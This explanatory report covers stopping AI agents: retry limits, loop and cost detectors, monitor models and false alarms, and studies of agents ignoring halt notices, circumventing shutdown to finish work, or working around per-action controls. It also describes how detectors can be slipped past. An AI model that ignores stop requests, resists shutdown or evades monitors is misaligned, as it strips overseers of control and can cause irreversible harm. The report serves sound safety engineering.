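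Someone also has to decide when a run with background work is over. Joshi notes that if the harness keeps the run open, the person may see "working" for an hour without knowing why. Many of the harnesses he tested appear to end the run while the background command is still going, then start a new run when it finishes. This complicates the Stop key, because it should kill the current run's commands but spare background work from earlier runs, such as a server the person is still using.

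### How retries multiply the wait

Even a well-chosen deadline applies only to one attempt, and several parts of a harness may each retry after a failure. In Joshi's harness, the code that sends requests to the model tries three times. The loop above it doesn't track those tries and runs up to six rounds, so one persistent failure leads to 3 × 6 = 18 requests.

If every request hung until a 60-second deadline and no other limit applied, the 18 requests would take 18 minutes, not counting the pauses between rounds. If the agent ran the whole operation three times, the 54 requests would take 54 minutes, even though each component's limit looked reasonable.

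When Joshi had his relay answer each request with an "overloaded" error, he observed all 18 requests. The errors came back quickly, so most of the time went into the five pauses between rounds, and the harness gave up after about 260 seconds in each of three runs. The harness had logged a stop time ten minutes after the start, about six minutes too late. Joshi then reconstructed what the chat window would have displayed. In three further runs, the harness stopped 5.0 to 5.2 minutes before the displayed time, which was visible for about 230 of each run's 244 seconds. The error was larger in single-task mode, where the stop time was 60 minutes after the start but the run ended after 286 seconds.

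The error arose because the harness had two limits. It would stop after ten minutes or five pauses, whichever came first, but the message included only the ten-minute limit. The attempt count was also wrong because it restarted in every round. Across the 18 requests, the window never showed more than "try 2 of 10", and the log recorded a failure "after 3 attempts".

One author ran these tests on his own harness, and nobody else has repeated them. In the overload runs, the relay produced every answer, so no model or real outage was involved. The tests show that nested retries can mislead the person watching, but not how common the fault is in other products.

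Joshi's remedy is to have a single function make every retry decision, with one time limit that starts at the first failure. To stay within that limit, each attempt may use only the time that remains. If the limit is ten minutes and 9 minutes 40 seconds have passed, the next request gets 20 seconds, even if its own deadline is normally 60 seconds. The display should also show the earliest time any limit could end the attempts. Otherwise, someone who reads at 10:00 that the harness will keep trying until 10:10 may come back at 10:10 and find that it gave up before 10:05.

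## How can software tell that a busy agent has gone wrong?

Deadlines don't help when every tool call returns promptly, so software also has to check what the agent is doing. The detectors that need the least computation count steps or money spent, and those that need the most run a second language model on a record of what the agent has done.

### Step limits

With a step limit, the harness counts its requests to the model and ends the run when the count reaches a fixed number. This stops any run that goes on too long, whatever the cause, but it doesn't help with an agent that starts deleting the wrong records at step 5.

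Past runs can show where to set a step limit. Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStop*, tested a small coding agent on 500 programming tasks with a limit of 100 steps. The agent solved 94 of them, and no run produced a correct answer after step 60. A limit of 60 would have saved up to 40 steps per run without losing a solution. But the right limit depends on the agent and the task. When the researchers had a related model answer questions from the web, successful runs usually took two to four steps, so a limit of 60 would have stopped failing runs far too late.

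### Spending caps

A spending cap ends a run when its total cost reaches a set amount, so it can catch a run with few but expensive steps. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that a model kept calling a tool that had already succeeded, in some cases for 37 hours. In one day, 83 calls to the model cost more than £400, or about £5 each. The report is unconfirmed, but 83 calls is fewer than the 100 or so steps that Joshi's harness allows in a single run.

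Joshi warns that a harness that checks its cap only after a model reply will overshoot while tools are running. Suppose the cap is $20 and the run has cost $19.50 when the model issues calls to five helper agents, which will cost $4 each. The run is still under its cap, so the harness starts the helpers, and by the next model reply the total is at least $39.50. If the harness runs the helpers one at a time and checks after each, it stops at $23.50. If it starts all five at once, a check after the first one finishes comes too late to save much. To stay under the cap, the harness has to set aside the maximum cost of each call before starting it. In this case it would refuse all five, because only 50 cents remain.

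The total also has to be right. Joshi's rule is to count every request the provider bills, including failed attempts the harness discards, and to charge the cost of helpers to the run that started them. If the harness doesn't know a model's price, it should refuse to start a capped run, because counting the price as zero would hide the spending. Background calls, such as those that check commands for safety, may not appear in any task's cost, which Joshi lists as an unsolved problem.

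### Repeated calls

A repeat detector keeps a list of recent tool calls. After each call, it removes details that always change, such as timestamps, and computes a hash of the rest. A hash is a short fingerprint that is the same whenever the data is the same. The detector then counts how often that hash appears in the list and raises an alarm when the count reaches a set limit.

The hash should normally cover the result as well as the call. An agent that checks on a software build every minute makes the same call each time, but if the answer changes from "40% done" to "60% done", nothing is wrong. A coding agent may also run the same test command after every edit. A detector that ignored the results would wrongly flag both agents.

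OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has a detector for stuck agents that is on by default. According to the documentation page *Stuck Detector*, it flags an agent as stuck after four identical calls with the same result, or three that end in an error. It also checks for three messages in a row without user input or meaningful progress, and for repeated errors about a conversation too long for the model. The detector examines only events since the user's last message, and it can halt the run by itself.

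The comparison includes the "thought", the reasoning that the model writes alongside a call. An agent could therefore go undetected if it makes the same call ten times but words its reasoning differently each time.

OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, allows more repeats before it steps in. Its documentation, *loop detection*, describes a detector that is off by default. When a user switches it on, it keeps the last 30 calls, warns at 10 repeats and blocks at 20, with a final limit of 30 across all its patterns. A later version of *loop detection* recommends the detector for smaller models and says the most capable ones rarely need it. When the detector checks shell commands for progress, it ignores details such as duration and process number.

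Even with the main detector off, OpenClaw runs a guard right after compaction, when the harness has replaced older parts of the conversation with a summary. If the agent's next three calls are identical and return the same result, the guard ends the run. The low threshold makes sense here because a summary can leave out what the agent has already tried.

Products also differ in what they count as a repeat. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, says in its *doom loop detection* that a repeat counts only if the model has seen the result and then makes the same call again. Five identical calls in one reply therefore count once. Using other tools in between doesn't reset the count, but changing the input does, so an agent that keeps searching for the same missing file under slightly different names would never reach the threshold.

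### Repeating cycles

Suppose an agent edits a line, runs the tests, undoes the edit and runs the tests again, over and over. No call directly follows an identical one, so a detector that checks only for consecutive repeats misses the loop. To find a cycle of length *p*, a detector compares each call with the one *p* places earlier. If enough calls in a row match, the agent is stuck in a loop.

OpenHands and OpenClaw both check for cycles of two alternating calls, and OpenHands acts after six cycles. The example above has a cycle of length four, so a detector that tries only *p* = 2 would miss it. A harness can test every length up to ten with almost no computation, but longer cycles take more calls to detect. Three rounds of a two-call cycle take six calls, while three rounds of a ten-call cycle take thirty.

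### No change in the state of the task

Software can also check whether the task is progressing. The harness measures a quantity every few steps, such as the number of failing tests or the number of customers marked as "reminded" in the ledger. If the quantity stays the same for a set number of checks, the harness raises an alarm. This can catch an agent that never repeats a call exactly but makes no progress.

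For an agent that operates a screen, the state can be the screen. The *Stuck detection* code in zeptoclaw, a small open-source assistant, hashes each screen and sets a threshold of three unchanged screens in a row. It also checks for the same action occurring three times in the last eight. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that revise a written answer over several rounds, by measuring how much the answer changes each round.

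The hard part is choosing what to measure. A coding agent may read twenty files before its first edit, so an unchanged project doesn't necessarily mean the agent is stuck. A clock in the corner of the screen gives every screen a new hash, even if the agent is stuck. An agent that edits a line and then undoes the edit also changes the state at every step, so the detector should compare the current state with all earlier ones, not just the last. A measure can also improve while the work gets worse, as when the agent deletes the failing tests and the count of failing tests falls to zero.

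### A second model that reads the actions

None of these detectors would flag the agent that emails reminders to customers who have already paid, because finding that error requires comparing the agent's actions with its task. A second language model can make that comparison.

Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent, uses a second model to look for loops that simpler checks miss. A proposed code change would start the model's checks after 40 turns instead of 30 and run them every 10 turns by default instead of every 3. It would also tell the model to examine the file paths, line numbers and content in each call, and to make an exception for batch work, since an agent that correctly makes the same change in thirty files could otherwise look stuck.

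Checking less often saves a lot of money if the monitor rereads the whole run each time. Suppose each step adds 500 tokens to the record. Over a 200-step run, a monitor that rereads everything at every step reads 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 200), or about 10 million tokens. Checking every ten steps cuts this to about 1 million, but the agent can take up to ten harmful steps before the next check. Liang and colleagues' monitor keeps the cost down by reading only the last three steps, so it can't detect trouble that shows only over a longer sequence.

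OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the company's internal use of a model that can work by itself for very long periods. Each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved, and the model sometimes worked around controls on single actions. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

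OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It gives no detection or false-alarm rates, though, and the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in a replay. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been adjusting it to interrupt users less often.

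### How false alarms add up

Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when runaway runs are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are runaways, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the good runs. It catches 90 runaways and flags 198 good runs, so only 90 of its 288 alarms (31%) are real.

The result depends heavily on how common runaway runs are and how often the detector flags a good run:

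| Share of runs that are runaway | Good runs wrongly flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| 1% | 2% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 90 | 20 | 82% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9 | 200 | 4% |

When a team makes its agents more reliable without changing the detector, a larger share of its alarms will be false.

The 2% in this example is a rate per run, but most detectors check many times during a run. If a detector has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each step, and the steps are independent, a good 200-step run has a 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%, chance of finishing without an alarm. The detector therefore stops 18% of good 200-step runs, and 63% of good 1,000-step runs. To stop no more than 2% of good 200-step runs, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% per step.

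In practice, the steps are not independent. A good run that looks odd at step 50 will probably still look odd at step 51. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two checks that each let 98% of good runs continue. If both checks stop the same runs, 98% survive, but if they stop different runs, only 96% do. By the same reasoning, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% at each of 200 steps could stop from 0.1% to 20% of good runs. Developers can't work out the share of good runs stopped from the per-step rate alone, so they have to measure it over whole runs.

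To set their threshold, Liang and colleagues scored each successful run at every scheduled check, took the highest score in each run, and chose a threshold that at most 5% of those runs would reach. But the threshold did not carry over well to new tasks. With the same agent, the monitor stopped 1.0% of successful runs on one set of programming tasks and 27.8% on another. Successful runs in the second set were longer, with a median of 16 steps instead of 13, so the monitor had more chances to raise a false alarm. The researchers think this and differences in the scores themselves may partly explain the gap.

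It also takes many test runs to show that a detector spares almost every good run. Ruan and colleagues calculate that a developer needs about 299 successful test runs, with no false stop among them, to claim with 95% confidence that a detector spares at least 99% of good runs. If the detector spared exactly 99%, the chance that all 299 runs would survive is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%. A claim of 98% needs about 149 runs.

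### Ending runs that will probably fail

Several research groups have tried to save money or energy by ending runs that are likely to fail. These runs are not necessarily stuck or harmful, but false alarms are a problem for the monitors that predict failure too.

Pham and colleagues designed AgentStop for agents that run on a laptop, where wasted work drains the battery. AgentStop uses information the model already produces, mainly the probability it assigned to each token it wrote. At each step, a set of small decision trees estimates whether the run will succeed from the ten lowest probabilities, the length of the output, and how much the output overlaps with the previous step. The trees use very little energy, whereas a second language model could use up the energy saved.

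Ruan and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations inside the agent's model (the numbers it computes while producing text) and checked each run at up to six points. In the first round, a monitor that used only visible behaviour was barely better than chance, while the activations already gave a useful signal. This method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial provider usually don't have. The researchers tested it on small models and on tasks of at most 20 rounds.

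*BAGEN* (2026) tested the simplest approach, which is to ask the agent's own model whether it can still finish the task and stop the run when it predicts that it can't.

| Study | What it saved | What it lost |
|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues, coding tasks | Up to 18–19% of wasted energy | Under 5% of successful runs |
| Ruan and colleagues, best result | 60% of generated tokens | About 10% of successful runs |
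| Ruan and colleagues, stricter setting | 45% of generated tokens | About 5% of successful runs |
| *BAGEN*, range across models | 28–64% of tokens in failed runs | 1.6–4.2 points of success rate |
| Liang and colleagues, first task set | 4.5% of the cost per solved task | 1% of successful runs |
| Liang and colleagues, second task set | 24% of the cost per solved task | 28% of successful runs |

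The savings are not directly comparable because each study measures something different. Pham and colleagues count the energy of a wrongly stopped run as wasted, so stopping runs too readily can increase the waste. Their predictions were also weak, with an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.7, and were no better than guessing for a smaller, 1.7-billion-parameter model.

The last row of the table shows how a lower cost per solved task can be misleading. On the second task set, the monitor cut total spending by about 45%, but the agent solved only 104 tasks instead of the 144 it would have solved without the monitor. An owner who needs the other 40 solutions has to pay for new attempts.

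According to Liang and colleagues, a monitor lowers the cost per solved task only if *g* > *m* + *r*, where *g* is the share of the agent's cost that early stops avoid, *m* is the cost of monitoring as a share of the agent's cost, and *r* is the share of successful runs that the monitor stops. On their first task set, using Claude Opus 5 as the monitor avoided 16.0% of the cost of running Claude Sonnet 4.6. But monitoring added 44.9% of the agent's cost and stopped 4.3% of the successful runs, so each solved task became about 35% more expensive. Opus 5 ranked failing runs better than any other monitor in the study, but it cost too much to use at every check.

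The savings can also depend on very few runs. A separate analysis of the small monitor's results on the first task set found that three runs accounted for about two thirds of the cost it avoided by stopping failing runs. Another team would need many runs to tell whether such a monitor was saving money.

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) limits the share of successful runs that the monitor may stop, based on how many false alarms the owner can accept. The monitor then catches as many failing runs as it can within that limit. It makes no decisions during the opening steps, when the signals are noisy.

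### Warn, pause or stop

When an alarm goes off, the harness can warn the model or pause the run until a person has looked at it, rather than end the run immediately. In the example with 288 alarms, stopping every flagged run would lose 198 good runs. Pausing the flagged runs would lose none, but at two minutes per alarm, people would spend 9.6 hours reviewing them.

A harness can warn a looping model without involving a person. The Gemini CLI code change *implement iterative loop detection and model feedback*, by the developer aishaneeshah, gives the model one warning before ending the run. When the harness first detects a loop, it cuts off the current reply and sends the model a message that describes the repetition and asks it to rethink its approach. This uses one of the run's remaining turns. A second detection ends the run, even if it is a different kind of loop. The count of detections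 resets when the user sends a new prompt.

Warnings can also do harm, since Vasudev and colleagues found that a correction can derail a run that would have succeeded. Gemini CLI doesn't show its usual loop notice on the first strike, whereas Joshi argues that the user should see every such intervention with its real count. He also warns against relying on standing instructions. In his harness, duplicate closing messages were as frequent as before after he added a sentence telling the model not to repeat itself.

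OpenRouter lets developers set a separate threshold for each response to repeated tool calls. The harness can record the repetition, block the call, stop the run, or hand the next turn to a stronger model and then switch back. Developers can also override the response for a tool whose calls often repeat harmlessly. If a developer sets a threshold for blocking but none for stopping, the model can keep requesting the blocked call until some other limit ends the run, and each request costs money.

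The right first response depends on what the agent can do. If an agent is repeating a web search, a warning is enough, because a few more searches use few resources. If it may be deleting the wrong records, the harness should pause every tool before investigating. In both cases, the harness still needs a limit that doesn't depend on any detector. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* puts the checks that need the least computation first and ends with a limit that no setting can switch off, so the loop ends even if every other check fails.

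## Will an agent stop when it is asked to?

When a person types "stop" into the chat window of a working agent, the harness may only add the word to the conversation. The word is then a request, and the agent stops only if the model takes it as applying to the current task and replies without another tool call. Pressing a Stop button usually enforces the stop, because the harness ends the loop itself, whatever the model would have done next. The harness still has to stop the processes and remote services that the agent has started.

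A request can fail because the model doesn't notice it, or because the model notices it and carries on anyway.

### A halt in the middle of a server check

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, measured these two failures separately. An agent had to check a server's health and write a summary. Its only tool ran commands on the server, and it typically ran about four read-only commands to check disk space, memory, load and the busiest programs. After the first or second command, the test harness delivered a halt notice telling any AI agent to issue no further commands, report what it had done and return control to its operator.

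In 20 trials, the notice came at the end of the command's output, where a server could place it without help from whoever runs the agent. In another 20, the same notice came as a separate message in the conversation. The 20 control trials had no notice. Munirathinam used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and counted an agent as stopped only if it ran no further commands.

Neither model stopped in any of the 40 trials with a notice. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was roughly the rest of the check. No agent mentioned the notice when it was in the tool output. All 20 agents that received it as a separate message mentioned it, but they tended to finish the remaining commands and write the summary first, and some apologised.

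(The control trials also exposed a mistake in the counting. At first, any reply that contained the word "recuse", the name of the signal, counted as mentioning the halt. The test account was called "recuse-demo", so one agent that had never received a notice counted as having acknowledged it. Munirathinam then switched to a stricter rule.)

An agent may be right to ignore a notice in tool output. Attackers plant instructions for agents in web pages and files, which is called prompt injection, and a well-designed agent treats such text as data. The separate message is therefore a better test of obedience, and the agents failed it just as completely.

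The agents may have been wrapping up rather than defying the request. Munirathinam concedes that the measure doesn't distinguish the two, and two more harmless commands matter little. But under the published rules for the signal, unfinished work is no reason to continue. If the remaining steps had been payments, the owner would have lost the money whatever the agents' intent.

### Differences between models

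Munirathinam then repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, placing the notice in the tool output after the second command. Gemini stopped in 16 of 20 trials and mentioned the halt in 19. It finished the check in all ten control trials, so it was responding to the notice. GPT-4o-mini, retested for comparison, stopped in none of its 20 trials. The rates are rough because there were so few trials, with 95% confidence intervals of 56% to 94% for Gemini and 0% to 17% for GPT-4o-mini.

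In a related experiment, agents that logged in to check a server's free disk space saw a notice that automated access was prohibited. The models that obeyed this notice best were not the ones that stopped best midway:

| Model | Withdrew when asked at login | Stopped when asked midway |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 40, over both rounds of tests |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

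Munirathinam suggests that withdrawing is easier at login because the agent has not yet invested in the task. This fits the two OpenAI models but not Gemini, which was more likely to stop midway than to withdraw at login. An operator can't use a model's behaviour at login to predict whether it will obey a request to stop midway, so each model has to be tested at both points.

Other instructions can also outweigh a notice. In a smaller set of login trials, the prompt told the agent that the server's owner had authorised the check. GPT-4o went ahead in four of five trials, although it had withdrawn in all five without that sentence. GPT-4o-mini still withdrew every time. Going ahead is arguably correct if the owner has given permission, but the agent's only evidence of that was the prompt.

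### When the harness ends the loop

Munirathinam's second task used simulated tools and six models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the notice was only a request, the agents stopped in 28 of 120 trials, or 23%. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its trials. The other five models stopped in 8 of 100, with none stopping in more than five of its 20. Across all 120 trials, the agents took 195 actions after the notice.

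In another 120 trials, the harness searched every tool result for the marker at the start of the notice and ended the loop as soon as it found it. All 120 runs stopped without further tool actions.

The harness never called the model again, so even a model that would have ignored every request would have produced the same 120 out of 120. As Munirathinam says, the result validates the engineering but does not measure the models' behaviour. The code worked with six models, including when a model issued several calls at once, and the harness never stopped a run by mistake in 60 control trials.

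The controls, however, contained only ordinary tool output. A harness that looks for a fixed marker could also stop if the agent opened a manual that explains the marker, or a web page where somebody had planted one. If a tool call hangs, the harness has no result to search, so a person who wants to stop that run needs a way to signal the harness directly. Munirathinam also notes that the harness has no control over an agent that works outside its loop.

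Claude Sonnet 5, the newest of the six models, also ignored the request in at least 15 of its 20 trials, so the problem isn't confined to old models. Several of the six were old by the time of the study. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, and companies have since replaced most of the other four.

### A more favourable result

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on a wider range of jobs with simulated tools. In one group of scenarios, a person or a monitoring system tells the agent to pause, for example while it is moving goods in a warehouse or dispensing medication. Another language model then plays a user who presses the agent to finish, perhaps because the work is nearly done or a deadline is close. The agent fails if it carries on, even if it claims to have paused.

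Each model ran 134 of these episodes, and language models judged the results. According to one judge, Llama 4 Maverick, the agents failed in about 12% of episodes on average. Most of those failures came from Llama 3.3 70B, which carried on in 91% of its episodes. Ten of the twelve models failed less than 10% of the time, including the two Claude models, which never failed.

GPT-4o-mini was one of those ten, although it never stopped during Munirathinam's server check. The scenarios may explain the difference. Jia and colleagues' tests focus on the interruption and give the agent tools for pausing or holding the work, so it can obey by taking an action. In the server check, the notice arrives without warning, and the agent can obey only by leaving the job unfinished.

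The 12% could also be quite different with another judge. With Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, agents resisted or delayed a correction in about 85% of the episodes that tested for it. Jia and colleagues, who used GPT-5.4 as the judge, list the same failure among the less common ones.

Neither study includes models released in late 2026. Compliance varies so much between models that the older results are a poor guide to the newer ones.

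### Users who change their mind

People often interrupt an agent to change its task rather than to end it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterruptBench, a benchmark that tests how agents handle such changes in 165 tasks on simulated websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. Each task starts with a request that is incomplete, mistaken or too detailed. When the agent is about 60% of the way through, the user adds a requirement, corrects an error or withdraws a detail.

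When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed the most tasks of the six models, about 55%, and Mistral Large 3 the fewest, about 23%. Agents that adapted usually did so within ten actions. On tasks where the user made a correction, most models completed almost none without it. When the user withdrew a detail, many agents would have succeeded without the message, which mainly helped them finish sooner.

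These rates don't show how much harm an interruption does. Zou and colleagues compared the interrupted runs with runs that never received the update, not with runs that had the full request from the start, so some of the failures are tasks the agent would have failed anyway. Few tasks, between one and five per model, succeeded without the added requirement but failed with it.

One failure resembles what happened in the server check. An agent was comparing walking and driving times on a map when the user told it to start from a different place. The agent received the message but left the old starting point in the form, so it reported times for the wrong journey. In a successful run, the agent edited the form and recalculated the route before it answered.

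InterruptBench never tests whether an agent stops completely. In its "retraction" cases, the user withdraws part of a request, and the agent still has to finish the rest.

### How learning can make an agent avoid interruptions

Researchers worried about stopping AI systems long before language models could run commands. One concern is that interruptions may change what a system learns. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. If people keep interrupting it in one place and it loses reward as a result, it may learn to avoid that place. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that it can also learn to seek interruptions. For example, if staff free a stuck robot by carrying it to its destination, the robot may learn to get stuck.

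*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) calls an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not distort what it learns. In the long run, its behaviour should approach what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it.

Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how it learns. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, the program receives a reward *r* and finds itself in a new situation *s*′. It then moves its estimate towards a target:

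- **Q-learning:** *r* + *γ* × the highest *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) of any action *a*′ available in the new situation
- **Sarsa:** *r* + *γ* × *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action that the program actually takes next

Here *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short corridor or a long way round. A delivery is worth 10 points through the corridor and 7 by the long way. Half the time, staff stop the robot in the corridor and make it turn back, and the late delivery is then worth only 2. For simplicity, *γ* is 1 and all the reward comes at the end.

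Sarsa uses the action the robot takes, even if staff forced it to turn back. It therefore values entering the corridor at (10 + 2) / 2 = 6 points. Since the long way is worth 7, the robot learns to avoid the corridor and the staff who might stop it there. Q-learning uses the best available action, which is to continue, even when staff made the robot turn back. It values the corridor at 10, so the robot keeps using it and staff can still interrupt it there.

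Q-learning therefore meets the definition, as long as the robot completes enough uninterrupted trips to learn the value of continuing. Standard Sarsa does not meet it, but Orseau and Armstrong describe a modified version that does, because it learns from the action the program would have chosen without the interruption.

A language model normally doesn't learn in this sense during a run, because its weights stay fixed. The problem could arise if a company trains a model on interrupted runs and gives them low scores. The model might then learn to avoid whatever leads people to press Stop, which could mean avoiding mistakes or hiding them.

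### Training an agent not to prefer longer runs

An agent that has never been interrupted may still resist a stop if it can work out that the stop would prevent it from finishing its task. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025, revised 2026) reported that some leading models sometimes get around a shutdown to finish their work. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that telling the models to allow the shutdown removed nearly all of this behaviour in two of the three that resisted most. He adds that the tasks involved no significant harm, so the results are weak evidence about whether an agent would resist a stop meant to prevent a disaster.

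Penalising an agent for disobeying a stop command doesn't guarantee that it will stop, because a large enough reward for the task would outweigh any finite penalty. Perez describes a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary scale of rewards can't express the rule that disobeying a stop is never acceptable. To express that rule, a developer would have to rank the stop command above every other goal.

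*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes removing an agent's reason to resist being stopped by training it to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would prefer a 50-step run that fixes six bugs to a 50-step run that fixes two, but it would have no preference between either of those and a run that ends after ten steps. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, this agent tries to do as well as it can while ignoring how likely each length is. It would therefore gain nothing by making a stop at step ten less likely. He argues that the agent would still be useful because it would work well for as long as it runs.

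Thorstad objects that an agent can often do more good in a longer run, and an agent trained this way gives that no weight. His example comes from work by Cullen and colleagues, who trained small agents to collect coins on a grid. The game lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. An agent with no preference about length chooses at random between the short and long games, so it collects fewer coins on average. It would still choose at random if the long game offered a thousand more coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the problem.

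The equivalent worry for a coding agent is that it would be as willing to give up early as to continue until the tests pass. A coin game can't show how serious this problem would be in practice. But the proposal deliberately removes the agent's preference for continuing, even though the owner sometimes wants it to continue.

Thorstad also argues that a request can give an agent a reason to stop. An urgent request to shut down is evidence that continuing may do serious damage, and an agent that cares about the outcome should take it into account. The argument depends on the agent believing the warning and caring about what the person wants. Perez concludes that where nothing inside the agent can ensure that it stops, the controls have to be outside it, in permissions and in layers that work without the agent's cooperation.

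### Why it is still worth asking

An enforced stop ends a run wherever it happens to be. In the invoice example, that could be after the emails have gone out but before the ledger records them. An agent that obeys a request to stop could mark the forty customers in the ledger before stopping. Munirathinam's rules for the signal allow the agent to take the smallest step that leaves things in a safe state, and it should then explain what it did and why it stopped.

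Each halt notice can also carry a reason and its own identification number, so the operator can later find out who asked which agent to stop, and when. The sender or the harness has to log each notice, because the agent may never mention it, as the server check showed.

The harness can combine a request with an enforced stop. It could ask the agent to stop, give it ten seconds to clean up with only the tools it needs for that, and then end the loop even if the agent hasn't finished. In the invoice example, the agent could still write to the ledger but no longer send email.

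If the agent is doing harm, it can do more in the extra seconds, such as deleting another 20 records in the deletion example. In that case, the harness should block every tool before asking for the report, so that the model can describe what it did but can't do more harm.

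## Do the stop controls in agent frameworks prevent further effects?

Many developers build on an agent framework instead of writing their own harness. A framework is a software library that supplies the loop and ready-made stop controls, such as approval gates, a cancel function and sometimes timeouts. A developer who uses these controls will probably assume that nothing more happens once a run is paused or cancelled. Khan tested this assumption on six open-source frameworks in *Stop Means Stop*, a July 2026 preprint, and found that it did not fully hold for any of them.

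### Khan's four conditions

Khan expects stop controls to meet four conditions:

1. While a run is paused for approval, no action that needs approval takes effect.
2. An action that a person rejects never takes effect.
3. Resuming a paused run does not repeat an effect that has already happened.
4. Nothing takes effect after the framework has reported a cancellation or a timeout.

The six frameworks were LangGraph (version 1.2.7 in the live tests), its JavaScript edition LangGraph.js (1.4.7), LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI (1.15.1).

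Khan tested the stop controls with short scripts, called probes, that involve no language model. Each probe runs a fixed workflow in the real framework, with harmless tools that record each effect in a log. The probe then pauses, rejects, resumes or cancels the run and compares the log with what the framework reported. In OpenAI's framework, where a model's reply determines each step, the script supplies the reply. An unusual model reply therefore can't cause a failure. Khan got the same results in at least three computing environments.

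| Framework | Parallel action takes effect during a pause | Effect repeats on resume | Effect lands after a cancel | Effect lands after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the tool runs on a thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool runs on a thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool runs on a thread | Yes |
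| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool runs on a thread | No |
| CrewAI | Not applicable, because people review only after the call | Not tested | Yes | The effect lands first, then CrewAI reports the timeout |

The table has no column for rejected actions because a rejection comes too late whenever the first condition fails. LangGraph and LangGraph.js share a design, so the first column shows failures in four independent designs, not five.

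### A refund that does not wait for approval

Suppose a developer builds a returns agent in LangGraph. After the agent reads a customer's request, the workflow splits into two branches. One asks a manager to approve a $200 refund, and the other pays it. The developer expects the approval request to pause the whole run, including the payment.

LangGraph works in steps and runs every branch that is ready in the same step in parallel. The refund therefore goes wrong as follows:

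1. The approval branch calls LangGraph's interrupt function, which suspends that branch.
2. The payment branch continues and sends the $200.
3. The step ends. LangGraph saves the state and returns control to the surrounding program, which shows the manager the request.
4. The manager clicks Reject, but the customer already has the money.

The manager can't prevent this by answering quickly, because the request appears only after the step has ended. When Khan varied the pause from zero to two seconds, the parallel effect happened in all 20 trials at each length. In a separate demonstration, the tool sent a real web request, which arrived 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

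In *Interrupt parallel branch execution*, a post on LangChain's user forum, the user gui asked how to end one branch when a safety check on another fails. According to the reply, LangGraph cancels the other running branches if one fails with an ordinary error, but a call to the interrupt function doesn't count as an ordinary error.

Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to check that the problem was not limited to a few hand-built examples. Each had three to eight nodes (units of work), including one approval request and one to three effects.

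| Position of the effect | Happened during the pause |
|---|---|
| Parallel to the approval, in the same step | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel to the approval, in a later step | 0 of 331 |
| After the approval, on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

The last row qualifies Khan's main claim. Khan describes the broken expectation narrowly, as the expectation that a refund will wait for approval if the developer requires it. In LangGraph the refund does wait, if the payment comes after the approval on the same branch. The broader expectation that pausing one action also holds back everything beside it is the one that fails. The developer of the returns agent can fix the fault by moving the payment after the approval.

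That fix is less obvious when a model chooses the actions. Suppose an agent asks in one reply to close a customer's account, which needs approval, and to pay out the balance, which doesn't. A manager refuses to close the account, but the payout has already gone through. The developer didn't require approval for the payout because it normally follows an approved closure.

### How often models trigger the leak

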